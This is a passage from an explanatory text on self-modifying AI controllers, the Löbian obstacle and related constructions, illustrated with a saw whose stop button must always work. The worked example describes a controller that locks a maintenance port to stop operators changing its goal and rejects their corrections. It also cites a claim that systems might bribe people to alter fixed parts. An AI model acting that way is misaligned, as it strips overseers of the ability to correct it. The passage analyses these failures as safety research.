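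EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π(o)),

where EU is expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1. A verifier checks the proof. If it is valid the agent does a, and otherwise it does π(o). The agent never needs to calculate EU, since a definition that proofs can refer to is enough.

If T is sound, this agent does at least as well as its fallback after every observation. There are only two cases:

- The proof is valid. Then T proves the inequality, so the inequality is true, and the agent takes an action at least as good as π(o).
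- The suggester returns an error or an invalid proof. Then the agent takes π(o), and the two sides are equal.

Neither case depends on the suggester's motives or competence. A bad suggester can waste opportunities or choose the least useful of the acceptable actions, but it cannot make the agent do worse than the fallback. This holds as long as the suggester eventually stops and affects the world only through its answer. The model does not cover a suggester that can write to the verifier's memory.

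Fallenstein and Soares propose "do nothing" as a fallback, since it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. With this fallback, the inequality prevents harm only if EU gives harm a lower value than doing nothing. Suppose EU measures only planks cut. Doing nothing scores 0 and no action can score less, so the verifier will pass every action for which the suggester supplies the easy proof, including running the saw with a worker's sleeve caught in it.

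If the fallback is to keep using a suggester and a verifier at later steps, the design becomes essentially a Gödel machine. The two-case argument then becomes problematic, because the agent has to repeat it inside T about its own successor.

### Requiring only that the constraint survives

A designer who does not trust the utility function can leave it out of the rule. The saw would then accept a program q at step t₁ only if T proves

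"if q takes over at t₁, then for every t ≥ t₁, B(t) → ¬M(t+1)".

The proof doesn't require a forecast of timber deliveries or of what the searcher will find next week. But the rule doesn't test for quality. It accepts a planner whether it cuts ten planks a month or a thousand, so something else has to choose among the permitted rewrites.

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a rule of this type in working code. The system is a tower of interpreters, in which each level runs the programs of the level below and a program can alter the interpreter that runs it. Every alteration must come with a proof, accepted by the proof checker Lean, that the altered interpreter is a conservative extension of the original, which means it can define expressions that had no meaning but cannot change existing results. One accepted alteration let a number act as a multiplication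 function, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) remains 3. The acceptance rule, which Amin calls the gate, rejected a wrapper that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists for it. The proposer can be a language model, since only the checker needs to be trustworthy. Amin's constraint concerns the behaviour of programs, which is much easier to axiomatise than physical things like relays and sawdust, but the code shows that a self-modifying system can run under a rule that makes no reference to utility.

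The proof must also cover the successor's acceptance rule, because a rewrite could otherwise replace it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that no constraint stored in rewritable code is firmly protected. They prove that a program with full power over its own code can reach any other program through some sequence of rewrites, and conclude that unconditional protection needs a boundary the program cannot change, such as separate hardware.

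However, their proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change. It shows that the forbidden program is reachable in principle, but a controller that requires sound proofs about its own rule need never reach it. The recommendation is still sensible because a false axiom or a flipped bit could defeat the internal rule, while a stop circuit wired outside the controller would still work. Even without such faults, no computable rule can accept every good rewrite and reject all others once proposals can refer to the rule, as Moser and colleagues prove.

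### GOLEM

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a design that uses prediction instead of proof and keeps a few parts fixed. He sketched it in a blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), and later named it GOLEM, short for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture.

In GOLEM, a searcher looks for new programs, a predictor estimates which future each would bring about, and a goal evaluator scores those futures. A fixed metaprogram then installs the operating program with the highest expected score. The searcher and predictor can improve too, and a hard-wired tester checks how well each new predictor would have forecast the system's recorded past. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes a later AI framework, adds tests before each installation and the option to roll it back. Rolling back helps with a bad cutting schedule, but it helps less if the new program has already injured someone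 or disabled the rollback.

The post places the goal evaluator outside the system, where it keeps applying the original goals. Goertzel conjectured that the system would keep its architecture and goals if those goals included preserving the architecture, the evaluator worked correctly, and nobody interfered with the hardware. He began a proof but did not publish one. When asked about the Gödel machine, he called it "obviously infeasible" and said that GOLEM could use heuristic search instead, though it was unclear what assumptions would then be needed to prove anything interesting.

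*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes a fixed GOLEM, whose metaprogram, tester, evaluator and record structure never change, from an adaptive one in which everything can change. The fixed version looks easier to prove safe, but by 2024 Goertzel had lost confidence in fixed parts for systems at or above human level. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) argues that the adaptable parts will often get around the fixed ones, and that a system could persuade or bribe people to change whatever it cannot change itself.

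Goertzel now prefers metagoals, which are goals about how the system's goals may change. One version relies on the contraction mapping theorem. If a process always brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion, repeating it leads to the same resting point wherever it starts. Goals that evolve this way would settle down. But the theorem does not guarantee that the resting point will match the goals people first installed, so the system's goals could be stable without following anyone's intentions. Goertzel says the approach is unlikely to give absolute guarantees.

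### Four changes to the saw

Suppose the controller's utility is the number of planks it cuts, and its present program will cut 1,000 this month. Suppose also that the fallback is to keep the present program, that further search would find nothing better, and that all the forecasts below are correct and provable. The table below shows what each rule does when someone submits a change.

| Change | Utility must rise (Gödel machine) | No worse than fallback (suggester-verifier) | Constraint must hold | Best predicted score (fixed GOLEM) |
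|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller installs a better planner: 1,040 planks | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| The controller makes its stop handler read the button only at even steps: 1,010 planks | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| The operators install a goal that also counts noise: 700 planks | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| The operators change the constraint so that the blade withdraws before the motor stops: 990 planks | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

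Only the constraint rule rejects the faulty stop handler. It still allows changes to the handler's code, such as a faster version that reads the button at every step. Requiring proof that a rewrite both satisfies the constraint and raises utility would reject the faulty handler and useless planners, but it would still block both of the operators' changes.

Every rule rejects the new constraint, but for different reasons. The utility-based rules reject it because withdrawing the blade takes time and loses ten planks. If it had saved ten planks, the Gödel machine would have accepted it, regardless of its effect on the workers' safety. The constraint rule rejects it because it violates the old formula.

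In Amin's tower, a program can change a constraint, the policy at one gate, by passing the gate one level up. The operators' repair would then have to satisfy a higher constraint, perhaps that the motor always stops within three seconds of a press. If that constraint is also wrong, they need another level. Goertzel noticed the same regress in his evaluator, which might need a grandparent to set the parent's goals, and concluded that the series has to end somewhere, possibly with a human. In a fixed GOLEM, the operators would have to open the machine and edit the evaluator by hand.

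Rejecting the new goal is the most serious failure, because corrigibility is largely meant to let people correct a wrong goal. Schmidhuber allows a Gödel machine to replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. For the saw, that means proving 700 > 1,000. The rule can accept corrections that score higher under the old goal, such as a quieter setting that also spares the motor and yields more planks, but not one meant to make the controller give less weight to planks.

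Weakening the inequality helps only a little. Schmidhuber also describes a version that requires the new program to be at least as good as the current one, which would accept a goal change that didn't reduce the number of planks. A suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is an idle motor could accept the noise goal, since 700 planks are better than none. But the suggester would have to propose that goal, and nothing in a search for the most planks would favor it.

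A utility-based controller will also act to keep its goal before the operators ask to change it. Suppose the operators will load a new goal tomorrow through a maintenance port that bypasses the acceptance rule. The controller considers a rewrite that locks the port. It cuts about 1,000 planks with the lock and about 700 without it, so the target theorem for the lock is true. A Gödel machine that finds the proof will lock the port, which the optimality theorem shows is better than waiting.

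The constraint rule would also permit the lock, because the lock leaves the stop button working. The rule accepts the noise goal when someone submits it, but it gives the controller no reason to let anyone do so. Adding a clause that accepts any change the operators sign would not help, because the controller would still gain by blocking their message.

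## Proving that a successor is safe, and why Löb's theorem blocks the proof

Suppose the controller is about to install a successor that will act on its own proofs and later rewrite itself again. The natural argument for safety is that the successor acts only on what it has proved, and that whatever it proves is true. The controller can establish the first claim by reading the successor's code. But if both programs use the same formal theory, a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the controller from proving the second.

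### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes Peano Arithmetic, and let □φ mean "φ is provable in T", as before. Löb's theorem states:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

According to Löb's theorem, T proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it proves outright. This restriction also applies to sentences that nobody has settled.

The proof relies on three facts about provability:

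- **A.** If T ⊢ ψ, then T ⊢ □ψ. Checking a proof is a calculation, and T can carry it out.
- **B.** T ⊢ □(ψ → χ) → (□ψ → □χ). A proof of ψ → χ followed by a proof of ψ gives a proof of χ.
- **C.** T ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ. This is fact A again, proved inside T.

The proof of Löb's theorem also needs a sentence L that refers to its own provability. For any φ, Gödel's numbering lets us construct an L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ".

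| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | The construction of L guarantees this |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | T proves the left-to-right half of line 1, so by A it also proves that this half is provable |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | B, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | B again, applied to the right-hand side of line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | C |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 together: if L is provable, so is φ |
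| 7 | □φ → φ | The assumption of the theorem |
| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 together |
| 9 | L | Line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1, so L follows |
| 10 | □L | T has now proved L, so A applies |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 together |

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ. Only line 7 assumes that T's proofs of φ can be trusted, and with that assumption T proves φ, whatever φ is. If φ is 0=1, line 7 is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent, and line 11 is a contradiction, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. A theory that proved line 7 for every sentence would prove every sentence.

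The controller can still assert φ once it finds a proof of φ. But T cannot prove in advance that the conclusions of proofs nobody has seen yet will be true, and a successor's future proofs are all of this kind. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes a logic in which Löb's theorem is not derivable, meant for agents that do not always know whether they know something. However, provability in arithmetic satisfies A, B and C, so Löb's theorem still applies to an agent that acts on ordinary formal proofs.

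### The step that the parent cannot prove

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying agents in 2013. Each agent in their basic model takes an action only after proving that the action will achieve a fixed goal G, and does not maximise anything. In the saw example, G is the constraint that the motor is always off one step after a press.

Call the present controller the parent, and write D(b) for "the successor takes action b". The parent reasons as follows.

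1. It reads the successor's code and sees that every command to the motor or the tools has to wait until a proof checker accepts a proof. So T proves, for every action b, that D(b) → □(D(b) → G).
2. It wants to conclude, for every action b, that D(b) → G.
3. To get there, it needs □(D(b) → G) → (D(b) → G) for every b.

Step 1 does not require the parent to predict what the successor will do, which is essential if the successor is to be more capable than the parent. The case is also easy if the successor finds no proof and does nothing, because an idle motor satisfies the constraint.

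Step 3 has the form □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem T proves it for a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe. Suppose the action is cutting the wire between the button and the controller. If T proved step 3 for this action, it would also prove that cutting the wire satisfies the constraint. The successor uses T too, so it could find that proof and cut the wire.

If T is sound, the successor will never find such a proof, and installing it is safe. The designers can conclude this because they believe T is sound. The parent accepts only what it can prove in T, and it cannot prove in T that T is sound. The Löbian obstacle is that the parent therefore rejects the successor, even though the successor may be a copy of the parent with a faster planner.

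Fallenstein and Soares find the same gap in the suggester-verifier design, where an agent takes a proposed action only with a proof that it is no worse than a default. To justify a successor of the same design, the parent has to prove three things:

- The value of the rewrite is the average, over what the successor might observe next, of the value of the successor's actions.
- A successor that simply followed its own default would do at least as well as the parent's default.
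- Whatever it observes, the successor does at least as well as its own default.

The first two are claims about the environment, and the parent may well be able to prove them. For the third, it can try to reuse its designers' argument that either the successor takes the default, or its verifier has accepted a proof that another action is no worse. In the second case, the parent again has to infer "this action is no worse" from "T proves that this action is no worse". By Löb's theorem, T can justify that inference for every action only if it already proves that no action is worse than the default, which would make the default what Fallenstein and Soares call "the worst of all possible policies".

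### Counting down through weaker theories

A theory can prove that a weaker theory is sound, so the parent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory than its own. Fallenstein and Soares describe a chain of such theories. T₀ is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. T₁ adds axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves about a number is true of that number. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. All these theories are consistent if ZFC remains consistent when one adds a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which is a very large infinite set. Mathematicians commonly make this assumption to show that ZFC is consistent.

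A controller that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains exactly the axioms that step 3 requires. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the controller uses T₀, and it cannot justify an eighth in the same way.

Starting at a higher level allows a longer chain of successors, but the chain still ends. Logicians can define an infinite level above all the numbered ones, and an agent that started there could give its successor T₁₀₀₀, T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, or any other finite level. Later successors would then have to count down from that number. Higher infinite levels have the same problem, since any descending sequence of levels ends after finitely many steps.

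The controller also cannot move up this chain. T₇ proves everything that T₆ proves, and T₆ can prove this. If T₆ proved that all of T₇'s conclusions were true, it would also prove that all of its own conclusions were true, which Löb's theorem rules out.

The operators could reinstall T₇ whenever the count ran low, because they do not have to justify it inside the controller's theory. The controller would then need the operators at least once every seven rewrites of this kind, which some designers might consider a safety feature. But the countdown alone gives the controller no reason to cooperate with the operators or to refrain from altering the count.

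### What a weaker theory cannot prove

Each step down loses some mathematical strength. T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, which T₆ itself does not prove. A chain that starts with Peano Arithmetic instead of ZFC gives a more concrete example.

In the hydra game, the hydra is a branching tree. The player cuts off one head at a time, and after each cut the hydra grows new copies of part of itself. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. For any particular height, Peano Arithmetic proves that the player beats every hydra of that height, but it cannot prove that the player beats hydras of all heights. The next theory in the chain can prove this, because Peano Arithmetic proves "for every height, there is a proof that the player wins", and the added axioms turn that statement into "for every height, the player wins".

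The difference matters when a program's safety depends on its finishing. A program that plays the hydra game to the end always stops, whichever hydra it is given. A controller with the stronger theory could prove this and accept a rewrite that includes the program, but its successor could not prove it and would have to reject the same rewrite. Few saw controllers need such a program, and one left with ZFC could still verify sorting routines, schedules and stop handlers. For an ordinary machine, running out of levels is a more serious problem than losing those theorems.

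The same gap can affect any constraint that begins "for every step t". In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) considers an agent that has proved "for every n, A(n) is provable" and wants to conclude "for every n, A(n)". He shows that no consistent theory of the usual kind always permits this inference.

His argument takes A(n) to be "n is not the code of a proof of 0=1". The theory proves in two cases that every instance is provable. If n is not the code of such a proof, a finite calculation confirms it. If n is the code of such a proof, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So if the theory could always infer the general statement from "every instance is provable", it would prove its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A controller might therefore know that it can prove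 the saw safe at any given step, yet be unable to prove that the saw is safe at every step.

### Gödel machines

Fallenstein and Soares point out that Gödel machines face the same problem. Such a machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite has higher utility than carrying on as before. If the rewrite installs a faster proof searcher with the same axioms, much of its value lies in the further improvements that the new searcher will find. To count those as improvements, the machine has to prove that the new searcher's conclusions will be true, and its axioms do not allow this. The machine could restrict itself to successors with weaker axioms, but then the axioms would again get weaker with each rewrite.

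Carrying on as before also means acting on proofs in T, which creates a further difficulty. To justify a rewrite, the machine has to prove that carrying on is worth less. But it cannot prove that T is consistent, and if T were inconsistent, the present searcher could find a proof of any target theorem and might happen to install the best possible program. Although this would be extraordinarily lucky, the machine cannot rule it out in T.

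Suppose the saw's new planner would cut 1,040 planks this month and the present one 1,000. To prove that switching is better, the controller must also show that, if it keeps its present program, no contradiction in T will lead it to adopt a program next week that brings the total to 1,060. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine cannot prove any action strictly better than continuing to run its present program.

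That conclusion seems too strong for cases in which delay does irreparable damage. If the blade will shatter in ten seconds unless the controller changes its program now, no program the searcher finds later can make up for the loss. The controller can prove this without assuming that T is consistent. Most improvements are less urgent, and for those the difficulty remains.

The obstacle also favors successors that do no proving. If a rewrite deletes the proof searcher and follows a fixed cutting schedule forever, the machine can forecast the successor's output directly. It must still compare that output with the value of carrying on, but it does not have to show that the successor's future proofs can be trusted. A machine that only maximizes utility may therefore find it easier to justify ending all later checks than improving the checker.

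### When the obstacle applies

The obstacle depends on how a successor decides what to do. In the table below, "trust" means the claim that whatever T proves is true.

| What the successor does | Does the parent need to prove trust? |
|---|---|
| Follows a fixed schedule and checks the button at every step | No. Reading the code is enough |
| Plans by any method, while a fixed guard cuts the motor's power after a press | No. The guard keeps the constraint whatever the planner does |
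| Searches for proofs and hands them to the parent, which checks each one before acting | No. The parent relies on its own check |
| Acts whenever it has proved for itself that the action is safe | Yes |
| Replaces the guard whenever it has proved for itself that the replacement is safe | Yes |

The fixed guard is the simplest way to avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem. The parent does not have to understand the successor's planner. The guard works even if that planner searches for proofs in an inconsistent theory, as long as the successor can neither rewrite nor bypass the guard.

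A successor that only searches for proofs can also be useful, but Weaver describes a limitation. Suppose the successor reports that it has proved a sentence A, which the parent needs in order to act. Even if the parent knows that the successor never makes mistakes, it learns only that A is provable, so it has to get the proof and check every line. That may be impossible in practice, because the shortest proof of A can be astronomically long even when a short argument shows that a proof exists.

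Designers can fix this case by programming the parent to act on a proof of □A as well as on a proof of A. Weaver notes that this does not solve the harder problem of a successor that takes its own actions, because the parent must then vouch for every judgement the successor might make instead of accepting one reported result. He suggests letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code.

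A controller can have somewhat more freedom if it applies different tests to actions and rewrites. An action in the world requires a proof that it keeps the constraint, while a rewrite requires a proof that the new program will apply these same two tests, with the same checker and the same theory T. The parent can prove this from the new code, without having to prove that the successor's conclusions are true. Anyone who believes that T is sound can then show by induction that the whole chain of programs keeps the constraint.

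Under this design, the controller can replace its planner any number of times, but it can never adopt a better theory. If an axiom about the relay is false, the operators have to correct it from outside. The design also needs a clear boundary between rewriting oneself and acting on the world. If the controller builds a loading arm that acts on its own proofs, building it counts as an action, so the controller must prove that the arm will keep the constraint, and the obstacle returns. Treating the arm as another rewrite would require defining which machines the controller has "built", which is hard. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that treat their own code as an ordinary part of the world, so that no such boundary would be needed.

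### Is the obstacle a real problem?

One objection is that the obstacle rests on confusing proof with truth. A logic is a set of symbols and rules for manipulating them, and its soundness depends on how those symbols relate to the world. No logic can guarantee its own soundness. A chess program whose rules omit castling may reason flawlessly from those rules and still be wrong about the game. Any agent that acts on its own proofs must therefore already assume they are sound, and that assumption comes from outside the logic. On this view, the agent can assume the same of another agent's proofs in the same logic, which removes the obstacle.

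Abram Demski replied by asking how an agent built on this idea would decide differently. If its designers add the assumption "logic L is sound" as an axiom, the agent reasons in a stronger logic, L′, and can trust successors that use L. But it cannot trust a successor with the same axiom, because that successor also uses L′. If every agent may instead act only on proofs in L, the decision to hand over control also needs a proof in L, and no such proof exists.

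The objector answered that trusting a successor's proofs and making sure it acts on them properly are separate problems, and that any definition of trust under which an agent doesn't trust itself must be faulty. Demski later conceded that he had been too rigid about the definition, but his formal point still holds for agents that require a proof before they hand over control. The objection shows that designers cannot avoid trusting T, and that they can build this trust into an agent's rule for acting, as they do by letting it act on □A. They still have to specify what the rule permits, and the obstacle returns whenever the rule requires a proof that a successor's future proofs will be true.

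Jacob Steinhardt, who had worked on both AI and program verification, made the more practical objection that an AI chooses its own rewrites, so it can choose ones that are easy to verify. It could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of regions, list every move between regions that a new program might cause, and check that none leads to a forbidden region. More generally, it could require each rewrite to come with a proof of safety. This would rule out some safe rewrites, but Steinhardt did not think it very restrictive, since such methods had already succeeded with fairly complex systems.

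Benja Fallenstein replied that work on the obstacle began with the requirement that each rewrite come with a proof. People consider such an AI safe because they assume that a rewrite with a proof of safety is safe. The AI needs the same assumption when it builds a successor that follows the same policy, but it cannot prove that assumption. Detailed analysis of a program might work for the next version, but not for version 1,000,000, which version 999,999 designs on principles that nobody understands today. Fallenstein thought the first version would have to reason in general terms that each version builds only safe successors because its predecessor did.

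Steinhardt was not persuaded, because human reasoning does not seem to run into Löb's theorem and he had seen no concrete example of a system that did. Everything he knew about program analysis suggested that systems would not. Fallenstein agreed about human reasoning but doubted that it could provide enough confidence for billions of successive changes. Toy models ran into the obstacle, but there was no realistic example because nobody could yet write down a realistic AI of the relevant kind. Steinhardt agreed that much of their disagreement was about whether reasoning less strict than formal proof could be safe enough.

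Suppose the planner sorts planks with a slow routine and someone proposes a faster one. The controller can prove that both routines always return the same list without trusting any future proofs, so the rewrite passes if the rule requires only that sorting still works. But the rule might also require a proof that the saw will always stop when its button is pressed. If the new program can go on to rewrite its own stop handler by finding proofs, the Löbian obstacle blocks even this change. It would also block keeping the old routine if the rule required the same proof for doing nothing. Steinhardt's methods suit rules that test one property of one program, while Fallenstein is concerned with rules that must guarantee the behavior of every later version of a program.

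*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. An agent can prove theorems of pure mathematics without observing anything, but proofs about its environment depend on arbitrary assumptions about how probable various environments are. This objection is fair for the saw's hardware axioms but weaker for proofs about code, because the controller can inspect code completely. Even those proofs assume that the hardware runs the code correctly.

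Fallenstein and Soares accept much of this. They say it is unrealistic for an agent to reason about its physical surroundings in formal logic, but they expect self-improving systems to use some formal logic when they need very high confidence about a successor's source code.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented Löb's theorem as an obstacle to one natural way of building an AI that can justify its own rewrites, but they did not claim that it would stop anyone from building a self-improving AI. Their paper contains two constructions in which each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, and no agent's theory falls below a chosen strength. Weaver calls these constructions clever but says that they have "a nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable without changing the problem itself.

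## Ways around Löb's theorem within formal logic

At the end of 2013 Benja Fallenstein added a third construction to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two. Instead of requiring the parent to fully trust its own theory, each construction gives the parent a different claim about its successor that it can prove. That claim may still permit too much, and any repair has to handle one small example correctly.

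### The report that never goes out

Suppose sawdust has jammed the saw's stop button. The controller can report this by pressing a second button, which calls a technician. The controller's goal is for the call to go out at some step, no matter which. At each step it can press the second button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step.

Write P(t) for "the controller presses the call button at step t", and Later(n) for "P(t) holds for some step t after n". The controller follows this rule:

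wait at step n if T proves Later(n), and otherwise press.

If T is sound, the rule is harmless, because the controller waits only when a later press will happen. Suppose T also contains full self-trust, so that it proves □Later(n) → Later(n) for every n. The controller at step n can then reason as follows.

1. At step n+1 the controller will either press or wait.
2. If it presses, Later(n) is true.
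3. If it waits, it must have a proof of Later(n+1).
4. By self-trust, Later(n+1) is then true, so a press comes after step n+1 and therefore after step n.
5. Later(n) is true in both cases.

This is a proof of Later(n), so the controller waits. It finds the same proof at every later step, so the technician never hears about the jammed button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. In their version, the agent presses a button unless it can prove that waiting is no worse.

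Löb's theorem already implies that a theory with this much self-trust is inconsistent, but the paradox also affects theories without self-trust, because line 4 uses trust only in the next version's theory. Suppose the version at step n uses a theory Tₙ, which proves that the theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true but not that its own are. Each version can still go through the five lines, so they all wait, and every theory in the chain has proved something false. An endless chain of such theories therefore cannot be sound, though it may be consistent. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists a note by Yudkowsky named after the paradox, and Fallenstein and Soares report that the note used the argument against one attempt to avoid the Löbian obstacle.

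A controller that uses plain ZFC presses the button, because it cannot justify line 4 and so finds no proof that waiting is acceptable. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

A deadline also prevents the controller from putting off the call indefinitely. If the call must go out by step 500, the version running at step 500 cannot leave it to a later version, so it makes the call. Giving later calls less value also works, because waiting is then worse than calling now. But designers would have to remember to add a deadline or this discounting to every task of this kind, including tasks the controller sets itself.

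### A chain of theories with a guard

Herreshoff's repair, called infinite descent, is a chain of theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, in which the numbers go up with each rewrite. The chain has no last member, so it never runs out as the countdown from T₇ did at T₀.

The obvious way to build an infinite chain of theories, each with axioms asserting the soundness of the next, produces an inconsistent theory. Let Uₙ be Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom □ₙ₊₁φ → φ for every sentence φ, where □ₙ₊₁ means "provable in Uₙ₊₁". No theory in the chain has an axiom about its own soundness, but U₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns any U₀ proof of 0=1 into a U₁ proof of 0=1. Since U₀ also has the axiom □₁(0=1) → 0=1, it proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's second theorem, is inconsistent.

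Herreshoff's construction puts a condition, the guard, in front of each axiom. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n is not the code of a proof of 0=1 in ZFC". Then Uₙ is Peano Arithmetic plus, for every φ,

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ).

If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is true for each number n, and Peano Arithmetic can prove it by decoding n and checking. So each Uₙ can remove its guard and use the guarded axiom. But no theory in the chain can prove "ψ(n) for every n", because that would prove that ZFC is consistent. The shifting argument therefore fails, since raising every index by one replaces each guard with the guard for the next number, and U₀ cannot prove that all of those guards hold.

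A controller that reasons in U₀ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in U₁, which can approve one that reasons in U₂, and so on indefinitely. Every theory in the chain contains all of Peano Arithmetic, so the agent's reasoning never becomes weaker than that. A designer who wants a stronger minimum can start from a stronger theory, as long as the guard then refers to an even stronger one.

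The drawback is that U₀ proves a false statement about numbers. U₀ can prove that if the guard held for every n, the shifting argument would work and lead to a contradiction. It therefore proves that the guard fails for some n, which means that some number codes a proof of 0=1 in ZFC. Yet it also proves, for each specific number, that the number does not code such a proof. These theorems never produce a formal contradiction, because a proof has finite length and can rule out only finitely many numbers.

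The false belief can affect what the controller does. Suppose someone proposes a rewrite that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and presses the call button if it finds one. U₀ proves that the search will succeed, so the controller can prove that the call will go out. If ZFC is consistent, as most mathematicians assume, the search runs forever and no call goes out. Infinite descent also fails the original test, since each theory fully trusts the next and the five lines go through.

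### Safe for κ steps

The other construction in the 2013 paper, Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, uses one theory for every version of the agent. The theory, K, is Peano Arithmetic plus a constant κ, which stands for some natural number that K does not specify, and for every statement φ(κ) the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ−1)).

Here □ means "provable in K". If K proves a statement about κ and κ is not zero, the agent may conclude the same statement about κ−1.

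The saw counts as safe at step t if pressing the button at that step stops the motor at step t+1. Each version of the controller acts only after proving that the saw will be safe for κ steps, starting with the present one. To see how a version approves its successor, suppose κ is 3 and a new version takes over at every step.

| Version running at | Must show these steps safe | Checks for itself | Gets from its successor's proof |
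|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 11, 12 |
| Step 11 | 11, 12, 13 | 11 | 12, 13 |
| Step 12 | 12, 13, 14 | 12 | 13, 14 |

If κ is 3, the successor to the version at step 10 will act only with a proof that steps 11, 12 and 13 are safe. The axiom lets the step-10 version rely on κ−1 of those steps, 11 and 12. It can check step 10 directly, which completes the three steps its own proof must cover. The successor then does the same one step later. If κ is 0, there are no steps to prove safe, so the argument works for every value of κ, and the controller can use it without being given the right value.

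The designers can draw a stronger conclusion than the controller can, because K's axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axiom is trivially true. If the axioms are true when κ is 2, then anything K proves about κ is true of 2, which is what the new axiom requires when κ is 3. The same argument extends from 3 to 4, and so on to every number. So when K proves "the saw is safe for κ steps", the saw is safe for any number of steps.

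The construction works only because K cannot prove what κ is. If the agent were told that κ is 3, K would prove "κ = 3" and the axiom would yield "κ−1 = 3". Together these give 2 = 3, so the theory would be inconsistent.

This repair passes the procrastination test. The controller can conclude from its successor's proof only that a later press will come if κ > 0. It cannot prove κ > 0, so it has no unconditional proof of Later(n) and presses the button. For the same reason, it cannot leave the decision to a successor that would act on proofs of its own. The stop constraint is easier to pass to a successor than a goal that something should eventually happen, because only the constraint can be divided into pieces of κ steps.

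Every proof about a successor must also include the condition κ > 0, and it is hard to say what κ means to the agent that uses it, since nothing on the saw corresponds to it. Another note by Fallenstein, which MIRI released in December 2013, discusses decreasing mathematical strength in one formalisation of the idea, so a design with a single theory does not automatically avoid the loss of strength seen in the countdown.

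### Trusting only what a calculation could refute

Infinite descent proves a falsehood because each theory trusts the next about every sentence. The stop constraint does not need that much trust. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a chain, found with Paul Christiano, that keeps Herreshoff's guard but puts a weaker promise behind it. Sₙ is Peano Arithmetic plus the single axiom

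ψ(n) → "Sₙ₊₁ is consistent".

For the stop constraint, the consistency of Sₙ₊₁ is enough to guarantee that what it proves is true, though consistency usually isn't. Suppose Sₙ₊₁ proves that the saw is safe at every step, but the saw fails at step 7,012. Running a model of the saw up to step 7,013 would confirm the failure. That is a finite calculation, so Peano Arithmetic proves that the saw fails at step 7,012. Sₙ₊₁ contains Peano Arithmetic, so it proves this too and contradicts itself. Sₙ can prove each step of this argument. Since Sₙ also proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can conclude that if Sₙ₊₁ proves the saw is safe at every step, then the saw is safe at every step.

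Logicians call statements of this form Π₁. They begin with "for every number t", and a finite calculation can check the rest for each t. If the theory describes the saw and its surroundings as a computable process, the stop constraint, ∀t (B(t) → ¬M(t+1)), has this form, and so does the requirement that, for every t, the constraint holds up to time t. The designers do not have to predict when people will press the button, because they can require the constraint to hold for every possible finite record of presses, and that requirement is also Π₁. A calculation must also be able to check the successor's choice of action, because the parent reasons about the sentence "if the successor does b, the constraint holds".

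With the call button, however, no calculation can reveal a failure to press it, because a press could still come after any number of silent steps. Sₙ therefore does not prove that Later(n+1) is true if Sₙ₊₁ proves it, so the controller cannot complete the five lines and has to press the button itself. If the task has a deadline at step 500, a calculation can check whether the button was pressed in time, and the controller can hand the task to a successor.

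Fallenstein uses the guard to argue that the chain is consistent. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent. Then some smallest number n would code a contradiction, and the guard would fail there, so Sₙ would have no more theorems than Peano Arithmetic. Sₙ₋₁ would be Peano Arithmetic plus the claim that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and so on back to S₀. This is a finite countdown of the familiar kind, and ZFC can prove every theory in it consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then S₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if S₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

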